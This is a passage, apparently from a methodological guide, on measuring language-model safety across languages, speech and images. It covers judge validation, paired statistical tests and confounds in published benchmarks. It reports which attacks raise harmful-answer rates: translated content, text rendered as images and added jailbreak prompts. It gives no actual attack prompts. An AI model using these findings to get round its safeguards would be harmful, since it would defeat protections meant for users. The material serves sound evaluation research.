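In the first test, GPT-4o scored English translations of the answers from the four closed-weight models that had to reply in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili. It had labelled 57.4% of the answers harmful in their original language and labelled 56.3% harmful in translation, an average shift of about one point.

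The second test used smaller samples of answers from all ten models. The researchers chose the answers so that about half had been labeled harmful before translation.

| Sample | Answers | Harmful before translation | Harmful after translation | Changed to harmful | Changed to harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo request | 163 | 46.6% | 57.1% | 31 | 14 |
| Swahili request | 148 | 51.4% | 58.8% | 18 | 7 |
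| Lao request | 75 | 49.3% | 58.7% | 10 | 3 |
| Haitian Creole request | 76 | 48.7% | 51.3% | 3 | 1 |
| Igbo answer required | 169 | 47.9% | 57.4% | 20 | 4 |
| Swahili answer required | 171 | 49.7% | 49.1% | 8 | 9 |

The increases were statistically significant for both Igbo samples and for Swahili requests, but not for the others.

The two tests' results may differ partly because the first test averages over Chinese and Hindi, which GPT-4o probably reads better than Igbo. The first test also covers only the closed-weight models. The small open models often wrote unusable answers in Igbo, and translation may turn garbled text into clearer English that looks more harmful.

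How the researchers chose the samples probably matters too. In the Igbo request sample, translation changed 31 of 87 harmless labels to harmful and 14 of 76 harmful labels to harmless, which raised the harm rate by about ten points. In the full experiment, GPT-4o had labelled about 63% of Igbo answers harmful, averaged over the ten models, so a smaller share of labels could change from harmless to harmful. If labels changed at the same rates there, translation would raise the overall harm rate by only about two points.

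The increase after translation could mean that GPT-4o misses harm in Igbo. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading a selection of answers in the original languages, labelled fewer of them harmful than GPT-4o did in each of the four lower-resource languages, which suggests that GPT-4o labels too many answers harmful. No native speakers of these languages labelled the answers, so it remains unclear which labels are right.

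The choice of translator also matters. The researchers also translated some of the answers with Microsoft's system. GPT-4o gave the original and both translations the same label for only 60% of the answers to Igbo requests and 86% of the answers that had to be in Swahili.

Translation is therefore more useful as a check than as a replacement for the original text. A researcher can run the judge on both the original and the translation of each answer, then send answers with different labels to a native speaker. English answers also need a control, because otherwise only the non-English answers are translated. Translating a sample of the English answers into the other language and back shows whether translation alone changes the judge's labels.

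### Validating the judge in each format

Researchers often use a judge model in languages where they haven't checked its accuracy. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used judge models in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language. But one study used a judge in five languages and checked it against people only in English. Fifteen of the 33 papers relied on judges from a single model family.

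The researcher should draw a separate sample for human labeling from each format and, within it, from both flagged and unflagged answers. If the study will compare models, each model needs its own sample, since the same judge can make different errors on different models' answers. Ideally, the samples should also include every type of harm. The researcher has to sample randomly within each group and weight each group by its real size when calculating the estimates.

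The labellers shouldn't know the judge's label, the model or, where possible, the format. For speech and image requests, the format is fairly easy to hide if the answers are in English text, though the researcher may need to mask phrases such as "the recording" or "the image". For translated requests, the language of the answer usually reveals the format. Bilingual labellers can score answers in both languages, in mixed order, so that at least the same person's standard applies to both.

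People make errors too, and their errors can also depend on the format. In Ivry and Watanabe's study, five raters heard dialogues without knowing which ones contained an unsafe turn. On average, they recognised 97% of the unsafe dialogues but called 15% of the harmless ones unsafe. Noe and colleagues found that two raters agreed less on answers to questions with images (a weighted kappa of 0.68) than on answers to matched text questions (0.81). At least two people should therefore label each answer, with a third to settle disagreements, and the paper should report their agreement for each format.

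Small validation samples can make a judge look equally accurate in every format. Yoon and colleagues had one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese choose the more helpful answer in about 100 pairs. The judge's kappa with these speakers was 0.66, 0.63 and 0.65 respectively. These similar values are reassuring, but samples of that size could easily miss a difference of 0.1. Because the comparisons were about helpfulness, they also don't show how well the judge recognises harm.

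A second judge model should come from another developer, because models from one company may share weaknesses or favour their own family. GPT-4o rated GPT-5's answers 0.85 points higher than people did on Noe and colleagues' five-point scale, a larger excess than for any other model it judged. Nawal and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 73% to 86% of answers, depending on the language. GPT-4o agreed with GPT-5.5, which is from the same developer, on 89% and 93% of answers in two other sets. Because the sets differ, these figures don't prove that sharing a developer raises agreement.

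A second judge also shows whether a gap depends on the choice of judge. When Nawal and colleagues required answers in the page's language instead of English, the harm rate for the closed-weight models rose under both judges, by 7.1 points with GPT-4o and 5.4 with GPT-5.5.

Agreement between judges can't replace human labels. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on answers to a request but were mostly wrong. Answers on which two judges disagree deserve extra human review, but the random sample still has to include answers on which they agree.

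For each format, the paper should report the judge's true positive rate and false positive rate, with confidence intervals and the number of human labels used to estimate them. It should also state the judge's exact version, its instructions, what input it received and how often its labels changed when it scored the same answers again. If the judge uses a scale, it is useful to report results at a second cut-off. In Nawal and colleagues' translation test, with a cut-off of 3 out of 5 for harmful answers, the labels before and after translation matched for 72% to 90% of the answers in the Igbo and Swahili samples. With a cut-off of 4, they matched for 90% to 95%, so many of the changes involved borderline answers.

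The number of human labels limits how small a gap in harm rates the study can interpret. Suppose the judge's FPR is near 5% in both formats, and people have labeled 300 answers as harmless in each. The margin of error on the difference between the two FPRs is then about 3.5 points. If harm is rare, judge error could therefore account for an entire three-point gap in measured harm rates, even if the two estimated FPRs are identical.

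## Analysing matched results: a multilingual study from prompts to conclusions

Suppose a model receives 200 harmful requests, each typed once and spoken once, and refuses 87% of the typed versions and 80% of the spoken ones. The uncertainty in the seven-point gap depends on how often the model refused one version of a request but not the other. The two rates alone don't show this, so the analysis has to keep the two results for each request together.

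### Pairing the labels

| | Refused when spoken | Not refused when spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Refused when typed | 150 | 24 |
| Not refused when typed | 10 | 16 |

The model treated 166 of the requests the same way in both formats. The other 34 are discordant pairs, requests that got different labels in the two formats, and the whole gap comes from them. If *b* requests met a refusal only when typed, *c* only when spoken, and there are *N* in total, then

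gap = (*b* − *c*) / *N* = (24 − 10) / 200 = 7 percentage points.

If the format made no difference to the refusal rate, a discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates the probability that 34 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 10. With *s* as the smaller of *b* and *c*,

*p* = 2 × [C(*b* + *c*, 0) + C(*b* + *c*, 1) + … + C(*b* + *c*, *s*)] / 2^(*b* + *c*).

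Here *p* is 0.024, below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Treating the typed and spoken answers as two unrelated samples would give a *p* of about 0.06 from the same data.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used a one-sided form of this test to detect whether a faster version of a model had become less accurate. They recommend removing items on which both versions always agree, because these take compute to run but provide no evidence of a difference. Removing them works for detecting a gap, but it inflates the gap's reported size. Without the 166 requests that the model treated alike, the gap in the example would be 41 points.

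The exact test is stricter than it needs to be, so it misses some real differences. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often it reports a difference when there is none, using 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. A test at the 5% level should do this at most 5% of the time, but the exact test's rate never exceeded 3.7%. They recommend the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided *p*-value and had a rate of no more than 5% in every scenario.

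Researchers often use a bootstrap to show how large the gap might be. A program draws 200 requests at random from the original 200, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and calculates the gap again. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. The program must draw each request with both of its labels, because drawing typed and spoken answers separately would break the pairs. In the example, the interval runs from roughly 1 to 13 points.

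### Repeated answers, voices and translations

If the researcher records those 200 requests in five voices, the study has 1,000 spoken answers but still only 200 requests. A model that refuses a blatant request in one voice will probably refuse it in the next. With *m* answers per request and a correlation of *r* between answers to the same request, *n* answers carry about as much information as

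*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

unrelated ones. If the correlation is 0.8, the 1,000 answers are worth about 240, and a margin of error that ignores this is only half as wide as it should be.

Translations of one request are related in the same way. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example from MGSM, a test of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping the versions of each problem gave 1.62.

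The simplest remedy is to calculate one difference per request. If a model refuses a typed request in five runs out of five and its spoken version in three voices out of five, the difference for that request is 0.4. The researcher then averages these differences and bootstraps over requests, keeping all the answers to each request together. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing test results, includes a bootstrap of this kind. The exact test doesn't apply to these averages, and it isn't valid on the pooled answers.

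Resampling requests doesn't capture the variation between voices discussed earlier, so the interval applies only to those five voices.

Answers can vary even when the voice and wording stay the same. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small open models 876 harmful requests, five times at each of four temperatures. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of requests got different labels, depending on the model. At a temperature of 1, 13% to 24% did. Numerical differences in the hardware probably caused some of the changes at temperature zero, and inconsistent judging caused others.

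Rerunning the same format shows how many discordant pairs arise without a format change. Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) did this in *SafeStart*, which tested whether a method for speeding up models weakens their refusals. They gave the unmodified models 472 harmful requests several times, in different orders. Between two runs of DeepSeek-V2-Lite with a jailbreak prompt, 17 answers changed from harmless to harmful and 19 changed the other way. Almost 8% of the pairs were discordant, but the net change was only 0.4 percentage points. Such random changes tend to cancel out, but they widen the margin of error.

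Collecting more answers per request reduces this noise up to a point. Miller's formula for the number of requests needed is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (*ω*² + *σ*₁²/*K*₁ + *σ*₂²/*K*₂) / *δ*²,

where *δ* is the gap to detect, *ω*² is the variance between requests in the true difference, *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² are the variances between repeated answers in the two formats, and *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the numbers of answers per request. For a test at the 5% level that should detect the gap 80% of the time, *z*₁ is 1.96 and *z*₂ is 0.84. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten in each condition reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6, because the questions themselves differ.

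### Correcting for many tests

A study with four models and three languages can easily produce dozens of *p*-values. If six independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 26%. With 21 tests it is 66%.

Holm's correction keeps that overall chance at or below 5%. The researcher sorts the *p*-values and multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, the researcher replaces it with the earlier value. Three *p*-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 become 0.03, 0.04 and 0.04.

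The result depends on which tests are in the group, so the researcher should choose the group before seeing any answers. Leaving out tests that found nothing makes the remaining results look stronger than they are. *evalci* therefore applies the correction to every comparison the program has run.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show equality

A test that finds no significant difference may have had too few requests to detect one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a researcher who wants to show that two conditions are practically equal has to test that claim directly. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then uses two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the whole 90%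 confidence interval lies inside the margin.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used an equivalence margin of 3 points. After they modified the speed-up method to protect refusals, the average harm rate across three models was 0.4 points higher than for the original models. The 90% interval ran from −0.6 to 1.6, so the rates were equivalent by that standard. But the researchers chose the margin after two of their models had already run, so those results could have influenced the choice.

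The margin should depend on what is at stake. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points. In its paired tests, four of 12 models scored significantly differently in the two languages, yet all 12 counted as equivalent because no significant difference exceeded 4.8 points. A 10-point margin may be reasonable for puzzles, but in a safety test where 2% of English answers are harmful, a rise of even 4.8 points would more than triple the harm rate.

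Showing equivalence takes many requests. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a planning formula for the case where the true difference is zero. For an 80% chance of success, it comes to about

*n* = 6.18 × *d* / *m*²,

where *d* is the share of discordant pairs and *m* is the margin. If 10% of pairs are discordant, a margin of 5 points needs about 250 requests, 3 points needs about 690, and 1 point needs about 6,200. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a margin in advance.

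A small gap in accuracy can also hide many changes in individual results. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed versions of a model differed by only 0.58 points in accuracy, but on almost 18% of the questions, one version was right and the other wrong. Reporting the number of these discordant pairs in each direction shows how much the results changed.

### Translating one part of a request

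The October 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues used most of these methods. The instruction and the harmful content of each request could each be in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gave nine versions of every request. Any other words stayed in English.

The main comparison is between a version of the request with only the instruction translated and one with only the content translated into the same language. It tests whether it matters which part is translated, which a study of fully translated requests can't show. Both versions mix two languages, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of translating a whole request.

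Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model answered every version once at temperature zero, with reasoning turned off. Two judge models, Claude Haiku 5.5 (the primary judge) and Qwen3.8-Flash, labelled every answer. Before collecting these data, Zhou and colleagues specified six tests for refusals. For each model, they would test the gap in Spanish, the gap in Chinese and the difference between the two.

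### From 300 requests to 190

Zhou and colleagues sampled 300 harmful requests from two English test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. Three language models marked the instruction and the content in each request by copying the exact words. At least two models agreed on where both parts began and ended in 245 of the requests.

Google's translation system then translated the parts separately, and a program put them back into the English sentence. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged whether each version was readable and kept the original's intent. A request stayed in the study only if all nine versions passed, which left 190 requests.

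| Source and type | Sampled | Boundaries agreed | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: copyright | 45 | 28 | 0 |
| HarmBench: chemical and biological | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| HarmBench: general harm | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| HarmBench: illegal activity | 48 | 42 | 40 |
| HarmBench: misinformation | 34 | 25 | 20 |
| HarmBench: harassment | 21 | 20 | 20 |
| HarmBench: cybercrime | 48 | 40 | 39 |
| AdvBench | 69 | 60 | 56 |
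| Total | 300 | 245 | 190 |

Seventeen of the 45 copyright requests dropped out because the models disagreed on the boundaries. The intent check removed the other 28. Translation can't be the main reason, because the judge marked 24 of the 28 all-English versions as having lost the original's intent, although they were exact copies of it. The judge may have been assessing whether the request was harmful at all. Including some unchanged originals in any meaning check is an easy way to find such faults.

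The 14 chemical and biological requests that dropped out at this stage failed for a different reason. The judge returned no verdict on most versions of them, possibly because its own safeguards blocked them. A missing verdict counted as a failure, so this technical problem removed most of the requests about some of the most serious harms.

The results therefore cover only harmful requests that split cleanly into two parts and whose nine versions all passed an automatic judge's check. They don't cover copyright and hardly cover chemical or biological harm. This would not have been apparent from the labels used for sampling, which placed 44 of the 45 copyright requests under "physical harm", a group that shrank from 79 requests to 15.

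Losing the copyright requests probably made the models look more consistent. In Larsen's study, Llama 3.1 8B fully complied with such requests in 46% of its answers, the highest share of any category, and 89% of the requests got unstable labels. If Gemini and DeepSeek behave similarly, including the missing requests would have lowered the refusal rates and added discordant pairs.

It is unknown whether the 110 lost requests would have widened or narrowed the gap, but a simple calculation shows how much they could matter. A gap of 5.3 points on 190 requests is a net difference of ten refusals. If the lost requests had no gap, the gap over all 300 would be 3.3 points. It would be zero if the lost requests had a gap of about 9 points in the opposite direction. Giving more weight to underrepresented categories can't correct for the loss of copyright requests, because none remain.

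### Controlling the amount of text

In a two-language pilot, Zhou and colleagues translated some qualifying phrases along with the content, so the content-translated version of those requests had two translated parts and the instruction-translated version had only one. Gemini's harm rate was 13.2 points higher for the content-translated version in the 53 requests with unequal numbers of translated parts, but the same for both versions in the 38 requests with equal numbers.

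This contrast is less convincing than it looks, because the two groups contain different requests and the figures count a request as harmful if either of two answers was. Using only the first answer, the gap was larger for requests with equal numbers of parts (7.9 points) than for the others (5.7 points). The pilot still gave the researchers a good reason to remove the imbalance, and in the main study they left all qualifying phrases in English.

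Each version in the main comparison has one translated part, but the parts differ in length. Across the 190 requests, the translated content averaged 14.3 characters in Chinese and the translated instruction averaged 6.1. A lower refusal rate with translated content could mean that models detect harm less reliably when the harmful words are in another language. It could also mean that models refuse less often as the amount of non-English text grows. Distinguishing between these explanations would require requests in which the two parts are equally long.

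Translation quality is another possible explanation. A back-translation measure indicated that translation preserved the instructions better than the content. Zhou and colleagues split the requests by which part was better preserved. The three positive gaps on Gemini and DeepSeek stayed positive in both groups, but the group with better-preserved content had only about 45 requests.

### Answers that broke off

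A limit on answer length can produce a false gap. An answer that breaks off may stop before the harmful details, so the judge labels it harmless. Refusals are usually short enough to finish. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, 10.0% of answers in Zhou and colleagues' tests broke off, and the share varied by 6.8 percentage points between versions. After they raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, 0.8% of Gemini's answers and none of DeepSeek's broke off.

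The problem can be worse when models answer in another language, because the same content often takes more tokens. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) set a separate limit for each model and language after a trial run. Even so, in Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, 12% to 22% of Qwen2.5-72B's answers to harmful requests broke off.

*Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) limited answers to 1,000 tokens in both English and Norwegian. About 70% of the answers that seemed to be cut off were in Norwegian. The researchers had to infer which answers were cut off from missing final punctuation, because they hadn't recorded why each answer stopped. Most model providers return the reason, and it is worth saving.

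They also excluded a question for a given model if a content filter had blocked it in any language condition. This keeps the sets equal in a study of how models write, but in a safety test it would discard some of the outcomes the researcher wants to count.

Empty answers raise a similar problem. Ten of Gemini's empty answers were in the nine-version comparison. Counting them as failures to refuse, instead of as missing data, would have increased Gemini's main gaps by 1.0 and 1.5 points.

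### What the paired tests found

The table shows the primary judge's refusal labels. A positive gap means the model refused more often when only the instruction was translated than when only the content was. The pairs column gives the requests refused only with the instruction translated, followed by those refused only with the content translated.

| Model | Language | Pairs | Gap in points | 95% interval |
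|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Spanish | 12 : 2 | 5.3 | 1.6 to 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chinese | 13 : 3 | 5.3 | 1.1 to 9.5 |
| DeepSeek | Spanish | 12 : 2 | 5.3 | 1.6 to 8.9 |
| DeepSeek | Chinese | 2 : 3 | −0.5 | −2.6 to 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Spanish | 1 : 0 | 0.5 | 0.0 to 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Chinese | 4 : 1 | 1.6 | −0.5 to 4.2 |
| Mistral Small 4 | Spanish | 28 : 2 | 13.7 | 8.4 to 18.9 |
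| Mistral Small 4 | Chinese | 18 : 13 | 2.6 | −3.2 to 8.4 |

For DeepSeek in Spanish, 176 of the 190 requests got the same label in both versions. The other 14 split 12 to 2, so the gap is 10 / 190, or 5.3 points. The exact test gives

*p* = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ = 0.013.

This was one of the six planned tests. The difference between DeepSeek's Spanish and Chinese gaps had the smallest *p*-value, so Holm's correction multiplies the next smallest by five, giving 0.065. The other two positive gaps on Gemini and DeepSeek have the same corrected value. None of the three gaps is significant after correction, although their intervals exclude zero, because each interval is calculated for a single comparison without adjusting for the others.

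A corrected *p*-value of 0.065 is still some evidence of a gap. The mid-*p* test would give 0.007 for the same split, or 0.037 after correction, and under the second judge both Spanish gaps remain significant after Holm's correction with the exact test. But choosing a test or a judge after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of planning them. Gemini and DeepSeek probably refuse less often when the content is in Spanish, but this needs confirmation on new requests.

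Mistral's Spanish gap is much harder to attribute to chance. A split at least as uneven as 28 to 2 would occur about once in a million times if both versions were equally likely to be refused. Zhou and colleagues added Mistral and GPT-5.4-mini after seeing the first results, so they treat the results for these models as exploratory. But the gap remains significant after correction for all 12 tests on the four models, and it is 12.1 points when measured with the second judge.

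Mistral's gap seems to come from translating the content rather than the instruction. Its answers were harmful for 11.1% of the all-English requests, 11.6% of those with only the instruction in Spanish, and 22.6% of those with only the content in Spanish. The longer translated text could still be part of the reason.

The Chinese results show why a non-significant gap should be reported with its interval. DeepSeek's interval lies entirely within 3 points of zero, so the data would support equivalence at that margin if the researchers had declared it in advance. Mistral's interval includes a gap of 8 points. Mistral's labels also differed between the two versions of 31 requests, compared with five for DeepSeek.

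Comparing significance levels can also mislead about whether language matters more for one model than another. DeepSeek's gap was 5.8 points larger in Spanish than in Chinese, which is significant after correction, while Gemini's gaps were the same in both languages. But the direct comparison of the two models gives a difference of 5.9 points with an interval from −0.5 to 12.4, so the data don't establish that language matters more for DeepSeek.

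It is also still unclear whether the gaps are specific to harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues ran the same comparison on 50 harmless requests and found no significant gap for any model, but the estimates ranged from −8 to 6 points.

### Checking comprehension and the judges

Gemini might refuse less often with translated content because it does not understand that content. Zhou and colleagues therefore asked it separately to state the instruction and the content of each version. It recovered both in 70.4% of cases. They then repeated the analysis using only the requests it had understood in both versions.

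| Language | All requests | Understood in both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5.3 points (12 : 2) | 4.6 points (7 : 1), *p* = 0.070 |
| Chinese | 5.3 points (13 : 3) | 6.0 points (9 : 1), *p* = 0.021 |

The Spanish gap hardly changes in size, so it loses significance mainly because only 130 of the 188 requests remain. Misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to explain most of Gemini's gap, although keeping only understood requests changes the population. The other models had no such check, including Mistral, where it is most needed.

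To check the judges, two people labelled 185 answers without seeing the model, the version or the judges' labels. They agreed on 183 refusal labels. The primary judge matched the final human labels on 182 answers for refusal and 178 for harm. It found 14 of the 15 harmful answers but also flagged six of the 170 harmless ones, so it counted 20 harmful answers where people counted 15. The judge's lower accuracy on harm is a good reason to make refusals the main outcome, as the researchers had decided to do after the pilot.

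The sample included only five or six answers for each combination of model and version, too few to show whether the judge made more errors on one version than on another.

In the pilot, replacing the primary judge with the second raised Gemini's overall harm rate from 6.4% to 17.4%. When a request counted as harmful if either of its two answers was, the estimated effect of translating the content fell only from 11.5 to 9.9 points. The second judge flagged nearly all the answers the first had, plus 266 more. These extra labels raised the harm rate by similar amounts for versions with and without translated content, so most of the increase cancelled out in the comparison.

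In the main study, changing the judge moved the harm gaps for Gemini and DeepSeek by at most 1.1 points. This stability may not hold in other comparisons, because the study's versions all had an English frame and differed in only a few words. Switching from text to speech or to a low-resource language may change the answers enough to affect one judge more than another.

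## What published cross-format comparisons changed besides the format

When a paper reports that images or speech make a model less safe, the format is often only one of several things that changed. The two conditions may contain different requests, or the image may carry only part of each request. The researchers may have reworded the requests, added a jailbreak technique in only one format, or judged the answers differently. Any of these differences can produce a safety gap even if the format itself has no effect. The results may still support a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper's abstract.

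### Different requests in each format

Lingua-SafetyBench, Shi and colleagues' ten-language set of image-text pairs, has two halves. In the "text-dominant" half, a harmful typed question comes with a harmless picture. In the "image-dominant" half, the image carries most of the harm and the typed question sounds innocent. Averaged over seven families of open models, the attack success rate was 47.2% for the text-dominant half and 32.3% for the image-dominant half. Shi and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive to explicit text than to harm in an image.

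But the halves contain different requests, from a different mix of sources. Both include requests adapted from VLGuard, an older image safety dataset, and requests written for the new benchmark. The table shows attack success rates for these two sources in English and Chinese.

| Model | VLGuard: image-dominant | VLGuard: text-dominant | New: image-dominant | New: text-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
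| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.4% | 4.6% | 24.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.2-V-11B | 35.7% | 12.2% | 18.2% | 21.0% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 49.5% | 12.7% | 27.2% | 73.6% |

For all three models, the image-dominant half looks more dangerous than the text-dominant half with VLGuard requests and less dangerous with the new requests. The text-dominant half contains 66% new requests and 9% VLGuard requests, so a different mixture could have reversed the headline result.

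The benchmark's comparison of languages is sounder because Shi and colleagues translated each text-dominant question and kept its picture, so the requests match. Qwen3-VL models gave harmful answers to 23.8% of these requests in English and Chinese and 35.7% in the other eight languages. The judge, GPT-5, agreed with people on 95.8% of sampled answers in English and 91.4% in Finnish, the lowest of the ten languages. The limit of 256 tokens per answer could hide part of the gap if it cut off more answers in the other eight languages.

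Shi and colleagues also ran a controlled test on three models, keeping the typed question the same and changing only the image. In English and Chinese, the attack success rate averaged 19.1% with no image, 34.4% with an image of random noise and 43.8% with the related picture. This test measures the effect of attaching an image, because the whole request stayed in the text. Part of the increase may be an artefact, since the questions often refer to the picture, and a model that doesn't receive one may only point out that it is missing. In the other eight languages, however, the noise image lowered Llama's rate from 20.4% to 17.3%. The results still show that an attached image can change how a model responds to the same typed words.

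Readers can introduce the same confound by comparing two papers whose requests differ in content. *RedVox* uses spoken requests that an ordinary user might make, including stereotypical content that breaks no obvious policy. *VoxSafeBench* uses openly harmful requests for its main comparison of typed and spoken refusals.

### Only part of the request in the new format

The image-dominant half of Lingua-SafetyBench has three versions, in which the image shows a harmful scene, a written key phrase, or both. Attack success averaged 21.2% for the scene, 35.5% for the written phrase and 40.1% for both. In the extended MM-SafetyBench described earlier, Lee and colleagues found the opposite order for requests about illegal activity, where a picture depicting the key phrase led to far more harmful answers than the written phrase did.

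Neither result shows whether pictures or words are more dangerous in general, because each version also depends on the typed text that goes with it. For many items, Shi and colleagues wrote one typed question for the scene and another for the words, so the typed text changed too. They found that scene and words together drew the most harmful answers in all seven model families, but not for the MM-SafetyBench requests about illegal activity.

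A two-phase study from February 2026 shows how changing the format of only some of the content can also hide a format effect. Professional red teamers, people who try to provoke harmful answers, wrote 363 requests with an image and a text-only counterpart for each. Most of the image requests (211) combined a harmless image with harmful typed text, so the harmful words were typed in both conditions. Only 89 put the words of the request into the image, and the other 63 combined a harmful image with harmless text.

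The attack success rates in the second phase were close for three of the four models:

| Model | With image | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 20% |
| Qwen Omni | 35% | 33% |
| Pixtral Large | 50% | 60% |

These small gaps are weak evidence that the models treat text in images like typed text. Only 89 of the 363 requests had words moved into an image. If that raised attack success by 10 points on those 89 and had no effect on the rest, the overall gap would be about 2.5 points. The paired requests also differed in content. One request with an image refers to "the person in this picture", while its typed version names a particular singer, so a model that can't or won't identify people from photographs gets less information from the image version.

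The study's strength is its labelling, since about 12 people rated each answer in the second phase without knowing the model or the format. Its conclusions about change between model generations are less secure because the first phase used a different panel of raters, and its published attack success rate for typed requests to GPT-4o is 4.3% in the text but 30% in a table. The second-phase figures are consistent and support the limited conclusion that three of the models were about equally vulnerable to these two sets of requests.

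### Rewritten requests

Some older test suites changed the wording on purpose. SORRY-Bench (Xie and colleagues, 2024) rewrote about 450 unsafe instructions in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, persuasive appeals, ciphers and translation into five languages. Because all variants of an instruction share the same original, the suite can show how a particular kind of rewriting affects refusals. The kinds aren't equivalent, because a persuasive appeal gives the model an extra reason to comply, whereas a good translation preserves the request. M-ALERT (Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) focused on translation, with roughly 15,000 prompts in each of five European languages.

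Later benchmarks took translated requests beyond text. Ceccatelli and colleagues turned them into speech for SpeechJBB, and native speakers checked both the translations and the recordings. Shi and colleagues paired each request from XSafety, an older translated text suite, with a related picture and had GPT-5 reword the question slightly to refer to it. Comparing the old XSafety results with the new ones would therefore mix the effects of the picture and the wording.

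*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) was meant to compare equivalent queries, but its text-only baseline involved a larger rewrite. The benchmark has 1,087 safety items in which the picture and the typed question each look harmless but are unsafe together. For instance, a user might show two cleaning products and ask whether they can go in the same bottle. For the baseline, Gemini merged each picture and question into one typed sentence. The share of safe answers was lower with the picture in 12 of 13 model configurations, and the average difference was 6.8 points. The exception was MiniCPM-4.5, whose share of safe answers was 4.7 points higher with the picture.

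The merged sentence has to state in words what the original left the model to work out, which in the example means naming the two cleaning products. Stating this outright may make a model more cautious even if the format has no effect, as *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) suggests. That study kept an unsafe image and the user's intent the same, and changed only whether the typed text was openly harmful or sounded innocent. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the openly harmful wording moved the internal activations clearly towards refusal, while a separate measure of the input's meaning stayed about the same. The study measured a tendency to refuse inside the models, which may not translate directly into refusal rates.

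The way items were selected could also have widened the gap. For the part of the safety set that came from existing datasets, Liu and colleagues kept a picture-question pair only if Qwen2.5-VL-7B had given it an unsafe or controversial answer. They did not filter the typed sentences this way. Suppose a model answers half of the requests unsafely in each format, and its failures in one format are unrelated to its failures in the other. Keeping only the requests it answered unsafely with a picture would raise the unsafe rate to 100% for pictures and leave it at 50% for text. Other models would show a weaker version of this effect if they tend to fail on the same items as Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

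The benchmark also measures needless refusals, but two of its tables give different results. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 63.1% of the harmless picture items in one and 84.1% in the other. The safety scores match in both tables, so those are the ones to use. They show that most of these models respond more safely when one sentence states a risk than when they have to combine a picture with a question to recognize it. A researcher could test whether images themselves weaken safety by comparing that sentence typed as text with the same sentence shown as words in an image.

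### An added attack technique

Researchers looking for weaknesses often combine a new format with a jailbreak technique. If the typed baseline is a plain request, the result reflects both changes. In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) avoided this by giving three models harmful requests as typed text and as an image of the whole request, each with and without a jailbreak prompt. They drew three samples of 140 English requests from a public test set and translated them into six other languages. The table shows the average attack success rates for English and Slovenian.

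| Model | Language | Typed | Typed, jailbreak | Image | Image, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | English | 1% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Slovenian | 2% | 1% | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Scout | English | 11% | 21% | 4% | 14% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Slovenian | 5% | 10% | 22% | 29% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | English | 2% | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | Slovenian | 9% | 14% | 29% | 26% |

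The results for Llama 4 Scout in English show why all four conditions are useful. Images lowered the rate of harmful answers by 7 points, both with and without the jailbreak prompt, while the prompt raised it by 10 points in both formats. A study that compared only plain typed requests with jailbreak images would have found harmful answers 3 points more common with images.

In Slovenian, images drew many more harmful answers than typed requests from all three models, with or without the jailbreak prompt. Each typed request and its image used the same translation, so a bad translation alone can't explain the gap, and with about 420 answers per condition, the gap is too large to be chance. The cause is less certain because Derner and Batistič had no comprehension check and set each request on a single line. Long requests therefore became very wide images, and a model that shrinks such images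 may misread some of the words. They also only spot-checked the judge. The Slovenian results show only that these three models, all released before mid-2025, gave more harmful answers to requests in this kind of image than to the same requests typed. The English results don't support a general claim that images are less safe.

Ceccatelli and colleagues also report SpeechJBB's attack, a set of deliberately disrupted recordings, separately from ordinary speech, so readers can leave it out when they compare languages.

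### A different judge or baseline

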